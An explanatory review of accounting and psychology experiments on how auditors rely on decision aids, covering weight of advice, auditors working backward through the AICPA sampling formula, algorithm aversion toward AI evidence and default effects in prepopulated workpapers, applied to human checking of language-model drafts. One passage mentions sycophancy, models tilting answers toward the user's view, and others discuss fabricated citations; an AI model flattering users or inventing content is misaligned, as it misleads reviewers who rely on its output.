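# What auditor decision-aid experiments predict about human review of AI output

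## What did the auditor experiments test, and how is that like checking AI output?

A decision aid is any tool that structures a judgment or recommends an answer, from a paper checklist to an AI system. Auditors and tax advisers have used such tools for decades, and since the 1980s accounting researchers have run experiments to test when these professionals ignore good advice, when they accept bad advice, and what changes either habit. The same questions now apply to people who check text written by AI systems called large language models. That text can contain statements with no basis in fact and can leave out things the reader needs.

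Accounting experiments are useful here partly because many of them test practising professionals on tasks close to their daily work, though some use students or online workers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 recent experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and 20 of them used novices.

### Audits, tax work and workpapers

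A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside auditor examines them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its *AS 1000*, on the auditor's general responsibilities, requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the statements are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, and then issue a report with an opinion. A misstatement is material if it could sway someone who relies on the statements. Much of the auditor's work is judging things like whether customers will pay what they owe, what a portfolio of loans is worth, and how likely it is that someone has falsified the accounts. A tax adviser works for the taxpayer instead, preparing returns, researching how the law treats a transaction, and judging whether a position would survive a challenge from the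 tax authority.

Auditors record all this in workpapers. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, which takes effect in amended form on December 15, 2026, defines this documentation as the written record of the basis for the auditor's conclusions. It covers the planning, the procedures, the evidence and the conclusions. An experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to tell from the papers what the team did, who did it and who reviewed it. The team must also keep any information on a significant issue that contradicts its final conclusion. Supervisors, quality reviewers and outside inspectors read the papers, and auditors new to a client read last year's papers to plan this year's work. Auditors therefore routinely check documents that somebody else wrote and start their own work from old ones.

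### Why firms built decision aids, and what kinds

In the 1980s the large professional firms promoted computer systems meant to capture what their best people knew. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, say the firms wanted to lower labour costs and share scarce expertise more widely. About a decade later the firms had nearly abandoned the effort, and Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance partly to explain why. The theory describes when professionals rely on such systems and how that reliance affects their judgment and skill. Firms have since returned to the idea, and they increasingly mandate particular systems for particular tasks. Sutton and colleagues treat reliance as a continuum, and an auditor who is required to use a system can still give its output a lot of weight or very little.

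The experiments used several kinds of decision aid. A checklist lists things to consider, such as warning signs of fraud, and leaves the conclusion to the auditor. A formula combines a few inputs with fixed weights, for instance to estimate from financial ratios the probability that the client will go bankrupt. An expert system is a program that applies rules drawn from specialists to the user's responses to its questions, then recommends an answer. A prefilled form already contains answers. In auditing, the usual example is the prepopulated workpaper, which contains last year's answers.

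AI systems are the newest decision aids. Audit firms use them to detect fraud and to evaluate the grades of commercial loans, according to Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. Some are static, while others revise their estimates as new information comes in. Gies College of Business (2025) describes a study by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford of how this adaptability affects auditors' reliance on the systems. Language models also draft memos and summaries. Firms are investing heavily in AI, and Moone (2026), in *Study*, notes that experienced auditors who do not know AI well may be less inclined to accept its output.

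These tools differ in how much work they leave to the person. An auditor using a checklist still has to produce the answer, but one given a prefilled form or a finished draft only has to check the answer it contains.

### The standard experiment

Researchers write a case, such as a fictitious client with accounts and supporting evidence. They know the right answer because they built the case around it or because a panel of experts agreed on one. They then randomly assign participants to work with or without a decision aid, or with a version of the aid that is right or one that is wrong. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill and diligence, so the aid is the likely cause of any difference in their judgments.

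In an example from medicine, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, worked with doctors and pharmacists to write nine patient cases, each containing one unambiguous prescribing error. On a simulated prescribing system, 120 medical students near the end of their degree worked through all nine. The system gave correct alerts in some cases, incorrect alerts in others, and none in the rest, with the pairing of cases and alerts randomised for each student. Students missed the error in 49.1% of cases without alerts and 8.3% of cases with correct alerts. When the system failed to flag the real error and flagged a safe drug instead, they missed it in 77.8%. Without the cases that had no alerts, we couldn't tell how many of those misses came from the faulty aid and how many students would have made anyway.

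Many audit questions have no known correct answer at the time of the audit, such as what a portfolio of loans will turn out to be worth. Researchers can still test how auditors respond to advice by holding it constant and changing one thing about it, such as its source. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which auditors received evidence that contradicted management's estimate, from a human specialist in one condition and from an AI system in the other. Comparing the two conditions tests for algorithm aversion, which means discounting advice more when it comes from a computer than when identical advice comes from a person. Without a known true value, the experiment cannot show which group ended up closer to the truth.

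### Accuracy and reliance are different measures

Accuracy is how close the final judgment comes to the right answer. Reliance is how far the final judgment follows the aid's output. For choices between fixed options, researchers often count how frequently people abandon their first answer for the aid's, a measure that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI (2025)* lists as the "switch fraction". For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

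weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

Suppose an auditor expects a client to lose $2.0 million on unpaid bills. The aid's estimate is $3.0 million, and the auditor settles on $2.4 million. The weight of advice is (2.4 − 2.0) / (3.0 − 2.0), or 0.4. It is 0 if the auditor ignores the advice and 1 if the auditor adopts it fully. If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined. The same problem arises with choices between fixed options. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI (2025)* points out that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed to begin with.

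People tend to give advice less weight than their own judgment. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Such averages can hide how a person uses advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. This person's average weight on advice is 0.3, even though they never compromise. For an audit firm, that is a very different risk from an employee who moves every estimate slightly toward the advice.

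Whether a high weight of advice reflects good judgment depends entirely on the advice. The auditor above has a weight of advice of 0.4 whatever the actual loss is. If the loss turns out to be $3.0 million, moving to $2.4 million cut the error from $1.0 million to $0.6 million, and full adoption would have removed it. If the loss turns out to be $1.8 million, the same move tripled the error, from $0.2 million to $0.6 million, and full adoption would have made it $1.2 million.

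There is a formula for the best weight, under some assumptions. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, consider a judge and an adviser whose errors are independent and scatter evenly around the truth. The best weight on the advice is then

judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + adviser's error variance)

where error variance is the average squared miss. If the judge's is 3 and the adviser's is 1, the advice deserves 75%. If they are equal, it deserves 50%. By the same arithmetic, an adviser with nine times the judge's error variance deserves only 10%, so someone who habitually moves about a third of the way gives too little weight to a good adviser and too much to a poor one. The assumptions matter here. An invented figure is not a noisy reading of the truth, and no amount of careful averaging makes it useful.

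Some experiments measure only how much people rely on advice. Aghazadeh and colleagues asked 410 online workers, not auditors, to estimate the value of a house. Participants then received advice from a human estate agent or an algorithm, always 6% below their own first estimate. Among people who were told nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, the mean weight of advice was 0.53 when the purpose was to decide whether to sell and 0.72 when it was to report the value on a loan application. These results are evidence about what leads people to rely on an algorithm, but they can't show who was right to do so, because the advice was based on each participant's first estimate rather than on what the house was worth.

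When a task has a right answer, researchers can identify when people rely on an aid too much or too little. Over-reliance is following the aid when it is wrong or does not apply, and under-reliance is discounting it when following it would improve the judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* applies these definitions to people who answer first alone and then with advice. They over-rely if they switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and under-rely if they keep a wrong answer despite correct advice. This comparison requires a first judgment made alone, which a person who opens a finished draft has usually not made. Researchers can instead plant errors in the draft and count how many the reviewer finds.

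### Fabricated content, omitted content and "omission errors"

Reviewers have to check for the two kinds of planted error in different ways. Fabricated content means statements, figures or sources in a model's output that have no basis in fact or in the documents supplied, such as a citation to a court case that never took place. Omitted content is material that the output should contain but doesn't, such as a landlord's right to end a lease early, missing from a summary of that lease. A reviewer can check a fabricated citation by looking for the source. Nothing in the summary points to the missing clause, so the reviewer has to know what belongs in such a summary or go back and read the lease.

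Auditors have long dealt with the same asymmetry. They test whether recorded sales happened by picking entries in the ledger and looking for the shipping documents behind them. They test whether the ledger is complete by starting from the shipping documents and looking for the entries, because checking ledger entries more carefully will never turn up a sale that nobody recorded. The PCAOB includes omissions in the financial statements among material misstatements, so an auditor is responsible for missing entries as well as false ones.

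Psychologists use "automation bias" to mean people's tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of finding and checking information themselves. They divide the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following the aid's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite contrary information.

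Skitka measured both with 80 undergraduates in a simulated flight task. Half had an aid that announced events on the instruments but stayed silent on 6 events out of 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who never had an aid missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong directive, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, although they knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. Despite these errors, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it.

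An omission error is a lapse by the reviewer, and it need not involve anything missing from a document. In the prescribing experiment, students who made an omission error left a harmful drug on the prescription, while those who made a commission error left a safe one off. Similarly, if a citation checker fails to flag an invented case in AI text and the reviewer therefore misses it, the reviewer has made an omission error about fabricated content. Accepting an invented statement straight from a model's draft is closer to a commission error. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, automation bias makes such inventions easy for users to overlook.

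Several audit situations resemble the review of AI output. For example, auditors often use valuation specialists for difficult estimates. *Evidence specificity and auditors' heuristic responses to human and non-human specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) cites research in which auditors fail to test the data and assumptions behind a specialist's figure, and other research in which they ignore the specialist's work. The table pairs this and other audit situations with their closest equivalents in AI review.

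| Audit situation | Similar AI review situation | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor receives an estimate from a specialist or an AI system | A professional receives a figure from a language model | Decide how much weight the figure deserves |
| An auditor opens a prepopulated workpaper | A professional opens a finished draft from a model | Find wrong or fabricated content already on the page |
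| An auditor uses a fraud checklist that lacks a relevant risk | A professional reads a model's summary that lacks an important fact | Notice omitted content |
| A supervisor reviews a junior auditor's workpaper | A professional checks a model's memo against its sources | Find fabricated content and notice omitted content |
| An auditor departs from an aid's recommendation and records why | A professional overrides a model's answer and may have to explain it | Justify the decision to someone else |

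## Why did auditors discount accurate aids, and do they discount AI?

In *The Effects of Decision Consequences on Auditors' Reliance on Decision Aids in Audit Planning*, Boatsman, Moeckel and Pei (1997) asked practising auditors to make a planning judgment about a case. The auditors then received a prediction from a real decision aid that estimates the likelihood of management fraud, and made a final planning judgment about the same case. The researchers could compare the two judgments to see whether each auditor changed their judgment after receiving the prediction, and in which direction.

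They found that some auditors ignored the aid and others shifted their final judgment away from its prediction. Suppose an auditor plans 400 hours of work and the aid's prediction implies 500. If the auditor ignores the aid, the plan stays at 400 hours and the weight of advice is 0. If the auditor cuts the plan to 350, the weight is −0.5. When the aid is right, that plan is worse than the one the auditor would have made without it.

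Auditors might ignore an aid for many reasons, including inattention or a belief that they have already considered everything in it. Shifting away from the aid's prediction is harder to explain by inattention, because the auditor has to notice the prediction to move against it. Shifting away could still be reasonable. An aid that is accurate on average can be wrong about a particular client, and the auditor may know something about that client that the aid doesn't take into account. The auditor may also fear missing a fraud far more than wasting a few hours.

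### Working backward

The auditors in Boatsman and colleagues' experiment were free to set the prediction aside. Some firms don't allow that and require the completed aid in the workpapers. An auditor who dislikes the output can then work backward, changing the inputs until the aid gives the answer they already prefer.

The best-documented case is a formula for sample sizes. An auditor who can't examine every unpaid invoice examines some of them, and has to decide how many. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes an aid for this. Farewell (2001), in *Factors Influencing Working Backwards Among Auditors*, sets out the 1999 version, which amounts to:

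sample size = (book value of the account / tolerable misstatement) × assurance factor

Tolerable misstatement is the largest error in the account that the auditor can accept without concluding that the financial statements as a whole are materially wrong. Calculating it is mostly arithmetic. The auditor looks up the assurance factor in a table, choosing the row based on how much they rely on other procedures that test the same thing, and the column based on the risk that an error arises and the client's controls fail to catch it.

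| Reliance on other procedures | Maximum risk | Risk just below maximum | Moderate risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Little | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Moderate | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Substantial | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Suppose an auditor is testing a $3.0 million account with a tolerable misstatement of $100,000. Dividing the first amount by the second gives 30. The auditor rates both the risk and the reliance on other procedures as moderate, so the factor is 1.6 and the formula gives a sample of 48 invoices. But before using the formula, the auditor thought about 35 would be enough. Changing the reliance rating from "moderate" to "substantial" lowers the factor to 1.2 and the sample to 36. Nothing about the client has changed, and the finished form looks exactly like one filled in honestly.

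That makes the behaviour hard to catch, but Kachelmeier and Messier (1990) tested for it indirectly, using an earlier version of the aid. Some auditors chose a sample size by intuition, and others used the formula. A third group supplied only the inputs, and the researchers did the calculation. This group didn't know how the formula would combine the inputs, so they couldn't steer toward a preferred number. Their inputs produced significantly larger samples than those of the auditors who had the formula, which suggests that the auditors with the formula had adjusted their inputs to bring the number down.

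Messier, Kachelmeier and Jensen (2001), in *An Experimental Assessment of Recent Professional Developments in Nonstatistical Audit Sampling Guidance*, repeated the test on the revised aid with 149 experienced auditors. The AICPA had cut the assurance factors, which formerly ran from 1.5 to 6, and this alone reduced sample sizes. In 1990, auditors using the aid had still ended up with larger samples than those using intuition, but in 2001 they no longer did. The AICPA had also added an optional worksheet for calculating tolerable misstatement, which made sample sizes much more consistent and slightly larger. Auditors continued to work backward, even with the worksheet.

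Both experiments compared different groups of people, so neither showed an individual auditor changing an input. The differences could also be innocent, since auditors who see what their inputs lead to might think harder about them, and auditors may differ on what counts as "moderate" or "substantial". Farewell therefore used software that recorded each participant's steps. The participants were seniors and managers at Grant Thornton, working on the case from the earlier experiments. Some used their own firm's aid and others used the AICPA's, and Farewell altered the aid for some people in each group. About 30% worked backward in every condition, although Farewell had expected auditors to do so more with an unfamiliar aid, because its results would surprise them more often.

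The 30% could be too low, because Farewell's software could not record an auditor who tried out combinations mentally before entering any. It could also include some who honestly changed their minds. Another of Farewell's results makes honest revision less likely to be the main explanation. Auditors who have tested more of a client's controls should need smaller samples, but working backward eliminated that relationship, so the sample sizes no longer reflected evidence that the aid was supposed to take into account.

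Grant Thornton also required a memo from any auditor whose sample size differed from the aid's by 10 or more. An auditor could get the same sample without a memo by changing an input instead, so a rule like this adds work for auditors who disagree with the aid openly but not for those who hide their disagreement.

Language model users can do something similar by rephrasing a question until they get the answer they want. This parallel is an inference, since the sampling experiments used a fixed formula rather than a conversation. If it holds, re-prompting should be easier than working backward through the AICPA table, which has only 16 cells, because a prompt can be worded in any number of ways. A colleague who sees only the last answer would not know that the model had given different answers first. A model's answers may also favor the user's view even when the user hasn't asked for that,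 which is known as sycophancy. AICPA's *Accounting Research & AI* (2026) lists sycophancy among the known biases of AI, and reports that in a poll at an AICPA conference, audit and accounting research was by a wide margin the most common use of AI.

### The same evidence from a person and from an AI system

None of these experiments shows whether auditors discount a machine because it is a machine. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested that directly in *Man Versus Machine*. The earlier version of their article, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the details.

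The participants were 170 audit seniors from the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, and averaged about four years of experience. Each played the auditor in charge at a fictitious bank, which had set aside money for loans that borrowers might not repay. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had set aside too little and so overstated its earnings by $28 million. The firm and the bank's managers disagreed about the value of the property behind the loans. The firm had looked at three price indices, while the managers had used only the two that gave the highest values. Management preferred no adjustment. The participants then said how large an adjustment they would propose.

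Half of the auditors received evidence from the audit firm's human valuation specialists, and the other half received an identical report from its AI system. Both groups read that the firm had invested heavily in the source, found it reasonably accurate and approved it as audit evidence. The researchers also varied how management had updated the property values, but kept management's figures the same. In one version management applied detailed market data uniformly, which the published article calls objective inputs. In the other it relied on the judgment of loan officers and credit analysts, which the article calls subjective inputs.

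| Mean proposed adjustment | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Management used subjective inputs | $22.13 million | $19.94 million |
| Management used objective inputs | $19.81 million | $11.20 million |

When management's inputs were subjective, whether the evidence came from AI or from people made no statistically significant difference to the adjustments auditors proposed. When the inputs were objective, auditors with AI evidence proposed adjustments $8.61 million smaller than auditors who got the same evidence from people. They moved 40% of the way from management's estimate to their firm's, compared with 71% for auditors with human evidence. Yet the objective inputs, which were market data, were at least as open to manipulation as the subjective ones, which were loan officers' opinions, because managers had picked the indices.

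Auditors rated management's evidence more highly when its inputs were objective, whether AI or another source had contradicted it. But higher ratings were associated with significantly smaller adjustments only when the contradiction came from AI. So the AI label seems to have made auditors easier for management to persuade, which is a narrower effect than rejecting AI outright.

The gap of $8.61 million is large and statistically strong, but the claim that it depends on management's inputs is weaker. The researchers dropped 29 of the 199 auditors for not correctly recalling which version of the case they had read, and the interaction is no longer significant when everyone is included. Twelve of the 29 came from the group that drives the result, which had AI evidence and objective inputs, and they made up about a quarter of that group. Only 4% of the participants had used AI on an audit. Commerford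 and colleagues point out that reluctance might fade as auditors get used to such systems, or grow once they see the systems make mistakes.

### Is it distrust of machines?

The simplest explanation is that people think less of advice from a machine. The experiment on the bank gives this some support. Auditors in both groups agreed that their firm considered the source credible, but those with AI evidence were more worried about its expertise. They also thought management would be harder to convince. But the source still had an effect when the researchers controlled for either concern. That effect could come from a dislike of machines as such, or from some belief about them that the questionnaire didn't capture.

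Experiments do not show a general distrust of machines across tasks. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes experiments from the 1990s in which people working on logic problems agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than when the same argument came from a human. They kept that preference even after seeing the system make mistakes. In other experiments the paper cites, however, people turned to human judgment after an algorithm had erred.

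Company executives didn't show the aversion either. Cassandra Estep, Emily Griffith and Nikki MacKenzie asked 115 financial executives to value a patent for a fictitious company after an auditor had proposed a lower figure. The company and the auditor each used either human specialists or AI for their valuations, which made four groups. According to Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026), executives at companies that used AI moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when it came from AI than when it came from a person, a difference of $1,045,391 in the patent's value. At companies without AI, the auditor's use of it didn't affect the executives' decisions.

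These executives accepted a lower value for their own company's asset, against a manager's usual incentive. Estep's explanation, in Goizueta Business School's *#Expert Research*, is that when a company uses AI itself, its executives take that as a sign that the method is acceptable and see the auditor's AI figure as more accurate. Georgia Tech's *The Use of AI By Financial Executives and Their Auditors* (2024) quotes MacKenzie describing the executives as cautious about AI but not averse to it.

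The comparison with the auditors is imperfect, because the executives were responding to an outside auditor, while the auditors were weighing their own firm's evidence against a client's. Still, a fixed distrust of machines does not easily explain the executives' behaviour. A preference for whatever method is normal at work would better explain both experiments, since the audit seniors had little experience of AI on the job and half of the executives read that their company already used it. If that is the reason, the aversion measured in *Man Versus Machine* should have weakened as firms put AI into everyday use.

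### Does AI threaten auditors' sense of their own skill?

Auditors may also discount AI because they feel it calls their own judgment into question. Farewell cites a similar explanation from 1981, that people resisted formulas as a "perceived attack on decision makers' prized judgmental ability".

Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues tested a modern version in two experiments in *Coping with changing skill requirements* (2025), since published in *Contemporary Accounting Research*. The participants were highly experienced auditors at major firms in the Netherlands, who worked in person with pen and paper. They first ranked their professional skills, and most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest.

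The auditors then did a seemingly unrelated task. A client had estimated an asset's value using an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts future cash into today's money. A valuation specialist told the auditors that the rate was aggressive. The specialist's conclusion and qualifications were the same in both versions of the task, but the specialist had relied heavily on AI in one and much less in the other.

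Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, report that auditors who had written about their weakest skills discounted the specialist's advice more, and thought the specialist less competent, when the advice relied heavily on AI. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not show this extra discounting. The second experiment added a neutral group who, according to Moone, wrote about what they had seen on their way to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than this group did.

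That last comparison matters most because, without a neutral group, the first result could mean only that some auditors behaved badly after the researchers made them feel bad. The second experiment suggests that auditors start out somewhat defensive and that a few minutes of writing about what they do well makes them less so. Such a short exercise shouldn't be enough to change a settled belief that AI is unreliable.

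The experiments are limited because the adviser was a person who used AI, and the auditors were partly discounting that person's competence. A threatened auditor might judge a colleague more harshly than software. Giving AI-based advice more weight improved judgment here because the researchers had made the client's rate aggressive and the specialist's advice sound, but it would not always do so. The same writing exercise might make auditors more receptive to bad advice, and testing that would require a version in which the specialist was wrong.

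### Or do people just dislike the answer?

Working backward fits this explanation best. The AICPA formula is a table and some arithmetic, and Farewell's auditors changed the inputs about as often with the aid they used at work as with one they had never seen. The main problem was therefore that the formula gave a different number from the one the auditors had in mind, not that it was unfamiliar.

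In an experiment with 432 employees, Ansari and Ghasemaghaei (2026, *Partner or Rival?*) varied how much an AI recommendation conflicted with the employee's own judgment. More conflict caused more cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that don't fit together, which increased aversion to AI. Conflict had a stronger effect on discomfort when people saw the AI as a competitor and when the decision was critical. So dislike of the answer and threat to one's skills may reinforce each other.

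People being audited also seem quite willing to accept a machine's answer if they expected it. *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations* reports that client managers offered larger concessions when an adjustment was backed by AI than when it was backed by human specialists, if the amount fell within the range they had expected.

In *Man Versus Machine*, auditors received the same answer whether the evidence came from a human or an AI, so dislike of the answer can't explain the gap between the two conditions. Dislike could explain why even the auditors with human evidence proposed adjustments $6 million to $8 million below their own firm's figure, since they knew management wanted no adjustment. On this reading, pressure from the client led every group to propose smaller adjustments, and the AI label made it easier to give in to that pressure.

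### Opacity and explanations

Many practitioners think auditors discount AI because it is a "black box", meaning that nobody can see how it reached its result. This matters to auditors because they must document the basis for their conclusions. If opacity were the main problem, auditors would prefer simple systems with fixed rules to systems that keep revising themselves.

Ulla and Commerford (2023) found no such preference in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, a working version of the article that *The Accounting Review* published in 2025. They gave 100 experienced auditors a case about an oil and gas company that had written down the value of a patent. The audit firm's system suggested a further write-down of $10.5 million. Half of the auditors read that the system used a static algorithm, and half that it used a learning algorithm, which adapts. The patent's value depended on natural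 gas prices, and the researchers also varied whether forecasts of those prices agreed or diverged widely.

When the forecasts diverged, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $6.59 million with the learning algorithm and $4.97 million with the static one. This difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, even with a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. When the forecasts agreed, the averages were $5.74 million and $6.73 million, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

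A second experiment is more convincing because it found the same pattern in a different setting. Ulla and Commerford had 145 online participants with business degrees estimate a patent's value, then gave them advice from either a learning or a static algorithm. The advice was always 20% lower than the participant's own estimate. Under high uncertainty, the weight of advice was 0.75 for the learning algorithm and 0.63 for the static one. Under low uncertainty, it was 0.62 for the learning algorithm and 0.64 for the static one. Participants trusted the learning algorithm more when uncertainty was higher, and greater trust went with greater reliance.

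This counts against the idea that people avoid systems whose workings they can't see. It doesn't show whether auditors prefer a learning algorithm to a human specialist, because neither experiment included one. Participants also read only a description of the system. Ulla told Moone that the way a firm describes its system can significantly affect how people rely on it. A firm could raise reliance by calling a system adaptive, even if adapting didn't improve its estimates.

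Even auditors who don't care how an algorithm works inside may want to know which methods and assumptions produced a particular figure. *Tell Me More?* reports an experiment in which auditors who received a less detailed explanation of a specialist's methods and assumptions thought less deeply about the evidence and made judgments consistent with algorithm aversion. Commerford and Holman reason that auditors who engage little with the content of the evidence fall back on an easy cue, such as whether it came from a person or a machine.

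Knowing how a tool was developed can also make auditors more willing to rely on it. In *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (2026), auditors who had inherited a data test from someone else were less likely to act on its warning sign of fraud than those who had helped develop it. Telling them how the test was developed, for example in a short memo, reduced the difference. The researchers attribute the effect to psychological ownership, the feeling that the test was one's own. This feeling might also explain why letting users give input to an AI can increase their reliance on it.

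### From numerical estimates to drafted text

Almost all of this evidence concerns numbers. Discounting should be rarer with drafts than with estimates, other things being equal, for two reasons. First, a person can move 40% of the way toward a suggested figure, but has to keep, change or delete a sentence that cites a court case. Second, rejecting a draft takes more work. The auditors at the fictitious bank could fall back on management's figure, whereas a reviewer who rejects a draft usually has to write another.

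The four explanations lead to different predictions about where it would appear. Those for text are inferences.

| Explanation | Numerical estimate from AI | Text drafted by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of machines | People give less weight to any figure with an AI label | Reviewers doubt the whole draft, true statements as well as false ones |
| Threat to one's skills | Professionals who feel weak in digital skills give the figure less weight | The same people criticise and rewrite more, above all where the draft does what they see as their job |
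| Dislike of the answer | The discount grows with the distance from one's own figure | Reviewers challenge conclusions they disagree with and check agreeable ones less |
| Opacity | People give less weight to a figure without methods and assumptions | Reviewers question bare assertions and are easier on passages with reasons and sources |

A direct test contradicted the first row. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked online participants to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm wrote each one. Participants didn't systematically favour the human answers. They weren't professionals reviewing work they would have to sign, but judging a written answer is closer to reviewing a draft than adjusting a loan estimate is.

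Of the four explanations, dislike of the answer has the broadest support and is the most worrying for reviewers of text, because it makes them suspicious in the wrong places. They have no reason to recheck a fabricated statement that supports what they already believe, but they may dispute a correct one they dislike, or prompt the AI again. This resistance depends on the reviewer having a view before reading, as Farewell's auditors did about sample size. Someone who opens a finished memo on an unfamiliar question may have nothing to compare it with, in which case this source of resistance disappears.

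If people discount output that comes without reasons, supplying reasons can overcome their doubts. An explanation of an estimate at least gives an auditor assumptions to test, but an invented citation looks like a real one until somebody looks it up. A reviewer who is reassured by the mere presence of sources will be least careful with the fabricated content that most needs checking.

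## When do professionals accept a wrong answer that is already on the page?

In a prepopulated workpaper, last year's answers stand unless the auditor changes them. That makes them defaults, and people tend to keep defaults even when they are free to change them. This tendency, called the default effect, also appears outside auditing. For example, more people become organ donors when they have to opt out than when they have to opt in.

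Experiments on prepopulated workpapers are the audit experiments that most closely resemble the review of a model's draft, although the wrong answers in the workpapers are outdated rather than fabricated. Such workpapers are common. Among the auditors in *Prepopulating Audit Workpapers with Prior Year Assessments* (Bonner, Majors and Ritter, 2018), 22% had used only prepopulated workpapers, 28% had used only blank ones, and half had used both.

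### Last year's ratings

Auditors plan their tests by rating the things that could cause a misstatement, such as how complicated it is to decide when the client should record revenue. A higher rating leads to more testing. An auditor who keeps an old rating after the risk has risen may test too little and miss a material misstatement, while keeping it after the risk has fallen wastes hours.

In the 2018 experiment, auditors with prepopulated workpapers were less accurate about risks that had changed than auditors with blank ones. Bonner and colleagues attributed this to the auditors keeping more of last year's ratings and working faster. The effect was smaller, but still present, among auditors with a stronger preference for accuracy.

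*Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* (Bonner and Majors, 2025) repeated the experiment with 111 staff auditors from several firms, who averaged about 14 months' experience. They read current facts about a client, rated 19 risk factors from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and wrote down their evidence. Eight of the risks had risen since the previous year, six had fallen and five had not changed. About half of the auditors worked in prepopulated workpapers and the rest in blank ones, but everyone could open last year's workpaper in a separate file. Half of each group also received a special instruction from their firm, which made four groups of 27 or 28 people.

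Bonner and Majors counted a rating as correct if the auditor moved it in the right direction for the 14 risks that had changed, or kept last year's rating for the five that had not.

| Group | Mean correct, 14 changed risks | Mean correct, 5 unchanged risks |
|---|---|---|
| Prepopulated, no instruction | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Blank, no instruction | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Prepopulated, with instruction | 9.26 | 4.48 |
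| Blank, with instruction | 10.11 | 3.89 |

Without the instruction, auditors with prepopulated workpapers got 53% of the changed risks right, compared with 70% for auditors with blank ones. Both groups had the same client facts and the same access to last year's answers. Auditors with blank workpapers could have copied every old rating, but only one at a time.

The auditors with prepopulated workpapers also had good reason to suspect the remaining ratings once they had corrected several, because almost three-quarters of the ratings were wrong. Someone reviewing a draft with one false statement in forty would have no such warning.

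Prepopulated workpapers helped auditors assess risks that had not changed. Auditors who had them rated 91% of these risks correctly, compared with 63% for auditors with blank workpapers. The auditors with blank workpapers tended to change these ratings too often, according to a summary of preliminary findings from USC Marshall, the researchers' business school.

The format that produces more correct ratings overall therefore depends on how many risks have changed. Here, auditors with blank workpapers did slightly better, with 12.96 correct ratings out of 19, compared with 11.96 for those with prepopulated workpapers. If each group's accuracy on changed and unchanged risks stayed the same, the two formats would tie when about 62% of the risks had changed. With only 5 of the 19 changed, auditors would get about 15.4 right with prepopulated workpapers and 12.3 with blank ones.

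That calculation gives every mistake the same weight, although some are more serious than others. Wrongly raising a rating wastes some hours, but failing to raise it when the risk has increased can let a misstatement through. A firm that adopts AI drafting could face the same trade-off. Starting from a mostly accurate draft may leave fewer mistakes in the final memo than starting from nothing, even if reviewers are poor at finding the draft's mistakes.

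### Why auditors keep the answer

Bonner and Majors propose three causes, one of which is implied endorsement. People take a default as a sign that whoever set it finds it acceptable, at least when they are unsure what to choose. Bonner and Majors cite an experiment in which participants could read either of two summaries. When only Summary B was on the desk and participants had to ask for Summary A, more of them read B, and they agreed more strongly that they had read it because the experimenter wanted them to. An auditor's default is set by the firm, and the auditor answers to the firm for the work.

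Another proposed cause is that people expect to regret a mistake more if they made it by changing something than if they made it by leaving something alone. Leaving things alone probably feels natural to auditors, who use the abbreviation SALY for "same as last year".

Auditors may also keep a wrong rating because changing it takes more effort. An auditor can keep last year's rating after finding a few current facts that fit it. Changing it requires reading and comparing more evidence from both years, then choosing between neighbouring numbers, such as 4 and 5 for a risk previously rated 3. Anticipating that choice may be enough to deter an auditor from considering a change.

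### The instruction that helped

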